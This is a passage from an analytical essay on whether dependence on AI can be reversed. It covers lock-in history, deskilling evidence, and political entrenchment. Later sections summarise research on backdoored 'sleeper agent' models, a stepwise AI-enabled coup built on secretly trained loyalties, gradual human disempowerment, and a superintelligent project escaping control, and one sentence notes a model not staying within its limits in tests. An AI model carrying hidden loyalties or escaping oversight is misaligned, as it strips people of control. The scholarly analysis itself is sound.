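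The technology that wins can also be the worse choice for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so no one ever chooses B.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Arthur assumes that adopters cannot wait and do not look ahead, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. If the gains from extra adopters level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur thinks the most common real case is simpler than his model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time circumstances change, users and other machinery have adapted to it. This is also the most likely way for a society to become stuck with AI.

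### The keyboard dispute

Economists have argued about lock-in mainly using the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, arranged the keys partly to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over production in 1873. By the 1890s other machines had solved the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible layout, but their makers still switched to QWERTY.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributes this to touch typing, which was adapted to Remington's keyboard from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most offices had. David identifies three causes of lock-in: technical interrelatedness, since a typewriter is worth little without someone who knows its keys; economies of scale, since a layout becomes cheaper to use as more people adopt it; and investment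 that is hard to recover, in this case the typist's training. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not change their habits, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists.

David also believed that the market had chosen badly. He cited a wartime US Navy experiment in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's patented layout had supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

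*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes a Navy study that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards. Their speed rose by 75 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for 18 typists who received more training on QWERTY. But the study's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's progress. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and, according to a later researcher, had run the experiment himself.

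Puffert concludes in his survey that each side is partly right. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, so the world has probably lost little by keeping QWERTY. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won, which depends on who taught typing and on which machines. QWERTY may therefore have won because of these historical circumstances, even if it does little harm.

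Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sort such cases into three degrees.

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. An early choice binds people later, but it was as good as any other.
- Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people regret and cannot cheaply change, although no one could have known better at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. Someone knew of a better course, or could have known, and people could have taken it at a cost lower than the benefit.

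They doubt that avoidable errors last, because someone who knows that B is better can make money by buying the rights to it and paying the first users to adopt it. Their main example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS machines, whose larger cassettes could hold more tape, went on sale in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months, so Betamax's long lead had not locked buyers in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix on modelling methods, still lists VHS among the inferior technologies that won, which suggests that such stories are hard to dislodge.

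This is a good argument about whether markets fail, but it does not show that people can undo their choices. Second-degree path dependence is no one's fault, but it is still practically irreversible if change costs too much. Collingridge feared this situation, in which people learn of a technology's harm only after it has become expensive to control. A society that came to depend on AI in good faith could be just as stuck as a careless one.

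### How Germany gave up nuclear power

A society can break lock-in, even in an industry with enormous fixed costs. Nuclear reactors supplied about 30 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2000, and the country closed its last three in April 2023.

Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed the first nuclear exit with the power companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could produce before it closed, based on a working life of about 32 years. In 2010 a new government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened a few months later. Merkel shut the oldest reactors within days, and in June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close all the others by the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the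 last three run for three and a half more months.

Germany's nuclear phase-out took 23 years, with two reversals and one delay, and it required other sources of electricity. From 2000, a law guaranteed producers of wind and solar power a fixed price for twenty years. Consumers paid for this through their bills, and by the late 2010s they were paying more than 20 billion euros a year. Arthur had suggested in 1983 that a government might underwrite a promising technology that individual adopters would not explore. Renewable sources provided about 6 per cent of Germany's electricity in 2000 and more than half in 2023.

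In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four power companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation for closing their reactors. The indirect cost was larger. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimated how power stations would have run without the closures of 2011. It found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, chiefly from deaths caused by air pollution. Supporters of the exit can reply that it also spurred the growth of renewable power, a benefit the comparison leaves out. But if the estimate is even roughly right, most of the cost of breaking this lock-in fell on people exposed to the added pollution.

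The timing made the exit easier, because the last three reactors had started up in 1988 and 1989 and closed near the end of the working life that the 2002 law had assumed. An exit within two years would have meant scrapping far more usable equipment. The exit has also become hard to reverse, because the operators have begun to dismantle the plants and their staff have moved on.

Germany shut down its nuclear reactors and got its electricity from other sources. Most AI users could likewise switch suppliers and carry on much as before. But if a society gave up AI altogether, people would have to do the work themselves again or leave it undone.

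### How many people and firms use AI

AI use has spread quickly but unevenly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

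Dependence on AI is better measured by what people would lose if they stopped using it than by how many use it. In the same McKinsey survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The others may have gained something that does not appear in their accounts, but few of them would be in serious trouble without AI. Software companies would lose more. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Anthropic is not a typical firm, and as an AI developer it has an interest in the claim, but other programmers are also having AI write more of their code.

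### Whether people lose the skill

A society can go back to working without AI only if someone still knows how to do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The study covered four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022, with AI introduced at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors who took part had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (The ASCO Post, *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*). They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before AI was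 introduced, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) examined without AI afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for it. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

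However, the study was observational, so other changes at the same time could explain its result. The doctors performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, and critics suggested that the heavier workload might have tired them. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Since trials generally show that such software improves detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, which would be easier to correct.

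The researchers did not test whether the doctors recovered their skills after working without AI for a while, which is what we most need to know. If practised doctors lose skill within months, they may well regain it as quickly. People who have never learned to work without AI are a greater problem. Suppose careers last 40 years and every newcomer to a profession trains only with AI from now on. After ten years, a quarter of the profession will never have worked without it, and after thirty years, three quarters. By then there might be too few people left to teach the skill, which is how MacKenzie and Spinardi expected bomb designers' skill to fade.

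### Money already spent

The owners of data centres have also made a commitment they cannot easily reverse. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware (2026) after their first-quarter results. Most of this money goes on data centres and their equipment.

Money already spent makes it cheaper to continue, though it is not itself a reason to do so. Suppose a company has spent 100 on a data centre that costs 10 a year to run. It will keep the data centre open as long as customers pay more than 10 a year, but it will build a second only if it expects them to cover the construction costs as well as the running costs. A fall in demand could therefore stop all new building while leaving every existing data centre in operation.

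Puffert calls this kind of lock-in the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment. Companies generally expect AI chips to be useful for about five or six years. The buildings and power lines last for decades, but they can serve other kinds of computing. If investment stopped, most of the lock-in would therefore fade within a decade. It persists because companies replace the chips before they wear out. Each replacement is an opportunity to stop, but investors have so much money at stake that they have a strong motive to oppose any government that wanted to use it.

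### When a firm should commit itself

Individual firms face a similar choice when they decide whether to rebuild their work around AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Full deployment brings profits at once but requires an investment the firm cannot recover. A pilot costs less and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the firm how to use AI well. After one period, the firm sees how far the technology has advanced and, if it has not yet deployed fully, decides whether to do so.

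The result depends on how much of the later progress an installed system can capture without another large investment, which Tewari calls modularity. In one of his examples, the technology is expected to become 80 per cent better by the second period. If the installed system captures a fifth of the improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If it captures four fifths, deploying is worth 0.358 and the other two values stay the same. Deploying is the best choice if the system captures about 48 per cent or more. Faster progress can be a reason to put off full deployment, because today's system would soon be out of date.

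Tewari's numbers are only illustrative. He works for a firm that invests in AI companies, and he acknowledges that his model leaves out strategic competition and the cost of building modular systems. The advice to begin with a pilot is still sensible, and it also benefits society because a firm running a pilot has usually kept its old way of working.

Tewari also argues for modularity, which protects a firm from price rises and faulty updates by letting it switch models quickly. But by making deployment safer, modularity also encourages firms to deploy sooner, and the more firms do so, the fewer remain that can work without AI. The firm in Tewari's model never considers going back, because a better technology is always worth more there. A society that discovered a serious harm from AI would want to go back, and changing suppliers would not help if all of them caused the same harm.

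### Three systems that people lost

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, on the grounds that the company had no proper legal basis for it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data.

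Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, but few determined users had to do without AI. Some disguised their location, others used Microsoft's rival chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and an Italian programmer soon offered a substitute called PizzaGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of GitHub programmers in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks increased. Using a larger sample in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found that experienced programmers did less routine work during the ban, but that beginners briefly produced more and better code. The effect was neither large nor uniform, but ChatGPT was only four months old, and few people had built their work around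 it.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested, some because their workflows no longer gave the same results, others because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

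GPT-5 was the better model by most measures, so anyone who cared only about what the model could do had a substitute immediately. The protests came from people who valued that particular model, as Katz values a particular forest. Their numbers shrank over six months, so most of them were probably attached to something they could eventually replace. OpenAI could ignore the rest because it alone controlled the model. A government that wanted to withdraw a popular AI companion would have to answer to such users as voters.

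On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies were to stop at once, but the Defense Department and some others had up to six months to phase the models out. A federal judge suspended the order about a month later, so no one knows whether six months would have been enough.

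The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Defense Department on the day of the order. The difference between a few days and six months is a fair measure of how deeply each agency had built the models into its work. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters can change suppliers easily, while a military command has to test the new model with its other software, obtain security clearance for it and retrain its staff.

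In all three cases, people mostly switched suppliers or waited for the old one to return. This is good evidence that users can leave a particular model. It is almost no evidence that they can stop using AI altogether, because none of the withdrawals was an attempt to do that.

### How reversible dependence is now

Replacing a particular AI system is easy at present. It takes days for ordinary uses and months for uses closely tied to other software. It is harder to judge whether a society could stop using AI altogether, because none has tried, but the indirect evidence is fairly reassuring. Nearly four fifths of American firms did not report using AI in 2026, and most people who now use it in their work learned to do that work without it. A country that decided to stop today could probably restore its earlier ways of working within a few years at a considerable but not prohibitive cost, though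 the change would be hardest for software firms.

A firm that stops using AI on its own loses much more than one that stops along with its competitors. Suppose two accountancy firms each cut their costs from 100 to 80 by using AI, and competition makes them pass the saving on to clients. If one gives up AI, it must charge 25 per cent more than the other and will lose most of its business. If both give it up, prices return to 100 and neither loses clients to the other. Each firm is therefore far more dependent on AI than the profession as a whole. David made the same point about the keyboard, where separate decisions kept everyone using a layout that only a joint decision could have changed. The problem is worse between countries, because no parliament has authority over all of them.

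Several developments would make dependence on AI harder to reverse. The most predictable is a generation that has never worked without it. Other systems may also become unusable without it. If courts, tax offices and insurers begin to produce more documents than people can read, for example, a small firm will need AI to deal with them, even if it would prefer not to use it. Programmers may also stop understanding the code that AI has written for them, and would then need AI to repair it.

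AI may also take on tasks that people never did and could not take over, most clearly defence against computer attacks. Criminals will keep the open models they have already downloaded, because no one can recall published weights. A country that gave up AI would therefore have to defend itself without it against attackers who still used it, which makes giving up AI harder even for people who never wanted it.

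Institutions can avoid some of this dependence if they accept a moderate loss. In 2013 the American aviation regulator, concerned that pilots were losing their skill at flying by hand, urged airlines to let them practise more often. Hospitals could have their doctors perform one colonoscopy in ten without AI. This would preserve the skill and show whether it was declining, which the Polish study could not establish. But if the software does find more adenomas, some patients examined without it would leave with a growth it would have caught. A hospital would have to accept that harm now to keep an ability to work without AI that it may never need, so few hospitals will do this unless all of them are required to.

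## Can a shift of power be undone?

Closing a reactor, withdrawing a model or making hospitals practise without AI requires a government that can act, and voters who can replace it if it won't. Political entrenchment weakens both. If AI gave lasting power to a small group, or took power away from people altogether, many reversible decisions would stand because nobody in charge wanted to reverse them.

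### How politicians make a victory last

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, define entrenchment as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be. A law that lasts only because people like it is not entrenched. Every country bans murder, for example, but a parliament could lift the ban tomorrow if voters wanted that. Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, describes much of today's politics as a struggle to make changes that are hard for opponents to undo. In an interview with DiMaggio (*Democracy's Long Game*), he contrasts this struggle with ordinary politics, in which the loser "can come back and fight another day".

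Levinson and Sachs mention two standards for whether an arrangement is "harder" to change. Changing it can take more than a simple majority vote, or more effort than creating it did. The US Constitution is entrenched by the first standard but perhaps not by the second, because its framers also needed more than a bare majority to adopt it.

Formal entrenchment works through legal rules about voting, lawmaking or constitutional change. To amend the US Constitution, two thirds of Congress must normally propose the change and three quarters of the states must ratify it. *How Secure Was Slavery in the Union* (Civil War Memory, 2015) quotes the historian Paul Finkelman on how well this rule protected slavery. If all 15 slave states had stayed in the Union and kept slavery, they could still have blocked an abolition amendment in 2015, because 13 of the 50 states are enough to stop one. Ratifying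 the amendment over their opposition would have required 45 free states.

Functional entrenchment changes who will fight for a policy without changing the rules. Congress could repeal Social Security, the American public pension, with an ordinary law. But the programme has created a large group of people who receive or expect a pension, and they defend it. President Franklin Roosevelt planned this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme.

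Politicians can also weaken their opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans curtailed the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which usually support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Other methods are to change who belongs to the electorate or to move a decision to a court or agency that the politicians' allies control.

Functional entrenchment is much harder to prove than formal entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs concede that Social Security may have lasted because most people still want it. It counts as entrenched only if a majority today would not enact anything like it, and no one holds a vote to find out. They also find that American courts and legal scholars condemn formal entrenchment but mostly ignore the functional kind. This matters for AI because a company whose systems did most of a ministry's work would be functionally entrenched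 even if the ministry could end the contract at a month's notice.

### Why slavery fell

The amendment rule protected slavery until the slave states left the Union. By 1860, Starr says, Americans had more money invested in slaves than in railroads and manufacturing combined. Slave owners believed they could keep this property only if they had power in the national government, so they wanted slavery to spread to the western territories. The North's free-labour economy was expanding into the same territories. Each side needed the national government's support, and the conflict ended in war.

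The American Civil War left the three-quarters rule for ratifying constitutional amendments in place but changed the balance of power behind it. By December 1865, 27 of the 36 states, exactly three quarters, had ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Eight of the 27 had belonged to the defeated Confederacy. *Book Review* (Saint-Paul, 2022), an essay on Starr's book, describes a general pattern in such cases. Entrenched rules stay the same while power shifts, and the tension can end in a violent crisis. On this view, entrenchment delays change and makes it more destructive.

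Entrenchment can also provoke the opposition that ends it. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right and so took most of the question away from state legislatures. According to Wolfe, in *The Eternal Power Elite*, opponents resented both the ruling and being shut out of the decision. He predicted that overturning *Roe* would show that popular resentment can defeat entrenchment. The court overturned it in 2022, after presidents had appointed enough new justices by the ordinary procedure.

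### Could AI remove the causes of change?

Entrenched orders have usually fallen because rulers died, their successors thought differently, rivals grew stronger or people refused to obey. Some philosophers think advanced AI could remove all four causes. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought.

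This sense is wider than technological lock-in because it does not require switching to be difficult. A dictator who could give up power at any moment, but never will, has locked in his rule. The feature need not stay constant either. Whether the United States or China became the dominant power might determine a great deal about the distant future, even if that country's system of government kept changing. The definition has no exact threshold, since it depends on what counts as "notable" uncertainty, and MacAskill accepts that lock-in is a matter of degree.

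MacAskill's first mechanism is a set of institutions that AI enforces. A dominant power could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It could then put the AGI in command of the police and the army, and store copies of its weights in several places. It could periodically run the original copy to check that the working versions had not drifted. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

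Within three years of the Constitution's ratification, Madison and Hamilton disagreed over whether it allowed a national bank, so even faithful founders can disagree about a case they did not foresee. MacAskill could reply that the arrangement needs only one arbiter whose answers everyone must accept, whether or not they are right. The greater doubt is whether anyone can be sure of having given an AI system the intended goal. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its limits even in tests, and an AI system that upheld a constitution for a thousand years would have to be far more dependable.

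The second mechanism is rulers who do not die. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The real Stalin died in March 1953, and his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him less than three years later. But the dictatorship survived until 1991. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that when a dictator dies in office, the regime nearly always continues. Death has therefore done more to change dictators' policies than to end dictatorships, and an undying ruler would remove only part of what has made dictatorships change.

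Rulers could also design their successors. Parents and teachers cannot determine what the next generation will believe, but developers choose how their AI systems should behave, though they do not fully succeed in making them behave that way. MacAskill argues that if most future beings are AI systems, whoever trains them could ensure that they support the existing order. A dictator would then need no secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, each society could train its AI systems to hold its current moral views and lose the fresh opinions that new generations have brought. People might one day also be able to make their own beliefs permanent, and a zealot who never wanted to doubt again might choose to do so.

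Finally, an entrenched order might have no outside rival able to overthrow it. One country could become too powerful for any other to challenge, or defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Most inventions might also have been made already, so that new technology no longer upset the balance of power. These are the most speculative parts of the argument. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders, but only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

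### From ten years to forever

Rulers would not need all of these means at once. In MacAskill's example, a world government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure itself for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Rulers who extend their power one term at a time can keep it permanently only if each term makes the next much safer. Suppose their first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every term. They have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, but they will certainly fall in the end. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. No government has achieved anything like this, but MacAskill argues that none has had the technology,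 so history cannot settle the question.

History offers evidence that rulers would try to entrench their power or values. MacAskill writes that Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them and that the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Entrenchment can also preserve something good. MacAskill thinks the American founders' liberal values might last an extremely long time if the United States led the development of superintelligence and built those values into later institutions.

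MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future were certain to be either very good or very bad, with even odds today. A fall of a third would then mean that events before 2100 had shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. That would be a very large change for one century, but it would leave much undecided. MacAskill presents the figure as his own view, without measuring it or deriving it from a model, and someone who doubted that AI would cause explosive technological progress could reasonably choose a much lower one.

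Others who find the argument plausible admit that little supports it. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century, named lock-in as one of the two weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes), he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report backs it.

### Seizing power quickly

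*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could take power suddenly. Today, anyone trying to seize a country needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. With AI, a coup could succeed despite such refusals.

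1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and AI researchers, so leaders depend on fewer people.
2. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company makes some of these systems loyal to himself. He may do so openly, by having them follow his orders instead of the law. He may also do it secretly, by training in a hidden loyalty before others put the systems to use.
3. His group keeps the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself.
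4. It then turns the army's own systems against the government, builds a force of its own, or uses an elected office to dismantle the checks on it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones.

Part of the second step has experimental support. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. But inserting flaws in response to a date is far simpler than serving one person's interests for years without being noticed. There is no evidence for the sequence as a whole, because no one has attempted it.

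The main objection is that the plotters need a large lead, but by Epoch AI's scores the leading developers are nearly level and open models are only months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a system's abilities do not by themselves give it power in the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists further reasons for doubt. Practical bottlenecks may slow AI's effects, and competitors may soon catch up. A company is less likely than a government to gain control of the world, because its own government has an army, can monitor it and can seize it by force. Other countries could threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips.

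These objections are strongest against a company that wants to rule the world. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs only enough obedient AI systems to replace the officials and soldiers who would refuse him. He does not need to be ahead of China or any AI company. Rivalry between developers offers little protection, since he can buy from any that will sell.

### Losing influence slowly

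People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that companies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot function without people.

1. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. This gives people some influence over all of them, even where they have no vote.
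2. AI becomes cheaper or better at these tasks, and competition pushes each institution to use it. One that holds back loses business or power to the others.
3. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, governments draw more of their revenue from AI, and AI systems produce more of what people read and watch.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can spend their profits on influencing laws, for example, and those laws can further reduce what people own.
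5. People may still vote and own property on paper, but they no longer have enough influence to change course.

The first steps have some support. The two accountancy firms in the last section show how competition can force each to use a technology that both could do without. Oil-rich countries partly test the idea that rulers listen less to people they do not need, because their governments can manage with little tax from citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no such effect. The best real comparison is therefore inconclusive, and in any case no oil state has managed entirely without its people.

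*The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, provides a basis for an objection. If AI systems do what their owners want, people can use them to copy any strategy that someone else might use to gain influence. They could then keep roughly the share of power they started with, much as a shareholder can share in a company's growth without working there. Christiano listed many ways this might fail. The most obvious is that people who live on their wages own little to begin with, so keeping their share would not help them much once the wages stopped.

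A related objection is that voters would notice falling wages long before they lost the power to tax the owners of AI. This is a good reason to think that democracies, at least, could avoid the process. The objection is weaker if countries fear that such a tax would drive AI companies abroad, or if each loss seems too small to justify the effort.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how soon a shift of power to AI could become irreversible. The paper describes a government that keeps moving its experts from long-term problems to whatever crisis is getting attention. As officials lose the skill to make decisions themselves, they leave more to AI, and so lose more of the skill. In the simulations, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal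 means of contesting AI decisions. Sahoo therefore wants to reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even if that is less efficient, and to require a supermajority to change the budgets of long-term institutions.

The dates deserve little weight. They come from equations about institutions that do not exist, in a single-author workshop paper, and no one has compared them with the decline of a real institution. Even without the dates, the proposal to keep officials in practice is sensible, for the same reason that hospitals might have doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI. But budgets that only a supermajority can change are a form of formal entrenchment, and voters would find mistakes in them harder to correct.

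The most important claim about both a coup and gradual disempowerment is that people could not recover, and there is no evidence for it in either case. A coup gives more warning, because it has identifiable leaders and a moment at which others can still refuse to cooperate. Gradual disempowerment may become irreversible without anyone being able to name the year it happened. It also makes a coup easier, because each official or soldier whom AI replaces is one fewer person who can refuse.

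### When the regulator cannot be removed

Most proposals for preventing such outcomes give some public body more power over AI, and that body might be hard to remove. Jack Clark of Anthropic, an early supporter of government rules on training large models, warned of this in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that "Policy is a ratchet" and that whatever power people give a government today is the least it will have in future. Clark guaranteed that people would not be able to take that power back.

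A weaker version of this claim has historical support. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and gave up only part of its new power afterwards. Starr gives the example of the emergency laws that Congress passed when it trusted presidents more. They did not clearly define an emergency, and in 2019 President Trump used them to fund a border wall after Congress had refused the money.

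But Clark's guarantee is false as a general rule. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and a decade later it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American air fares for about forty years. Both regulated a technology, and powerful industries were used to them. Removing a regulator is hard but seldom impossible, as long as the legislature that created it remains stronger than the regulator.

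In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, fears that regulating the most advanced AI models could create an imbalance of power that might be "impossible to undo". He was responding to a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for these models. He argues that a general-purpose model can always do harm in the wrong hands, so a regulator who demands a guarantee of safety has to keep the public from using it directly. Ordinary people would get a restricted service, while a few companies kept the full model and could use it to build better ones and draw further ahead. Ambitious people would then try to take control of the companies or the licensing board.

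He would rather regulate how people use AI in risky settings such as medicine, require companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models as a check on concentrated power. His argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If it does not, he thinks licensing would be a mistake that society could live with.

Howard's warning about concentrated power is in tension with his claims that criminals and rival companies will inevitably steal or copy model weights, and that thousands of companies could afford the roughly 100 million dollars that GPT-4 may have cost to train. If those claims are right, the full models would not stay with a few companies for long. He could reply that even thousands of companies are a small part of humanity, but power would then be much less concentrated than he warns. He also claims that developing a model can't be harmful,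 because models do no harm until someone uses them. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, which shows that models can do harm before any release.

Howard's argument about regulatory capture, in which companies come to influence the body that regulates them, is stronger. A licence that keeps out competitors is valuable, so its holders have good reason to defend the body that issues it, much as pensioners defend Social Security. Licensing would then be functionally entrenched, even if a parliament could repeal it by a bare majority. This has happened in other industries, but the claim that it would give a few companies permanent power over everyone else is still conjecture.

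An international authority could be even harder to remove. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which describes itself as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual papers, considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. By default, the project's board would decide what its AI systems obeyed. If those systems quickly improved themselves into superintelligence, the project could disarm other countries and stop them from building superintelligence of their own. It might choose to share its power, but no one could force it to. The note treats this as a serious possibility but does not estimate its likelihood.

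If this is a real prospect, the note argues, it would be better for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project than for one company or one country to run it. Company boards have no experience with political power, and a chief executive might simply ignore the board once he had AGI. With several governments in charge, the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The note recommends a coalition of democracies over a worldwide body partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents overall approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Such a coalition would leave most of the world's people without a vote on an authority that might rule them, although the note argues that they should share in the benefits and receive credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

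Votes within the coalition would have fixed weights. If the weights followed population, a country could create millions of digital citizens to outvote the rest. The note says that fixed weights could become very unfair over time. The US Senate is an example. Each state has two senators, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. By 2020 it had nearly 70 times as many, and the smallest states still had no reason to agree to a change.

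The note recommends making the arrangement explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, so that such mistakes don't become permanent. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American member more than half of the votes. When permanent rules replaced them in 1973, the United States accepted a smaller share of control, which shows that a dominant country can keep such a promise.

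The Intelsat precedent is less reassuring than it looks, because Intelsat ran communications satellites and its members could have used ordinary diplomatic and commercial means against a partner who broke the agreement. Whoever controlled a superintelligent system when the agreement expired might have nothing to fear from refusing to renegotiate. MacAskill's path to permanent rule also begins with an interim government that is secure for ten years. An expiry date would restrain the project only if other members could still enforce it, for example if the system needed each member's approval every year to keep running. Engineers can already build software that stops without such approval, but no one knows whether this requirement would stop a superintelligent system whose operators wanted to keep it running.

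## Does partial reversibility weaken the case for special authorization?

A developer who wants to release a new AI model without a special vote can offer a short argument.

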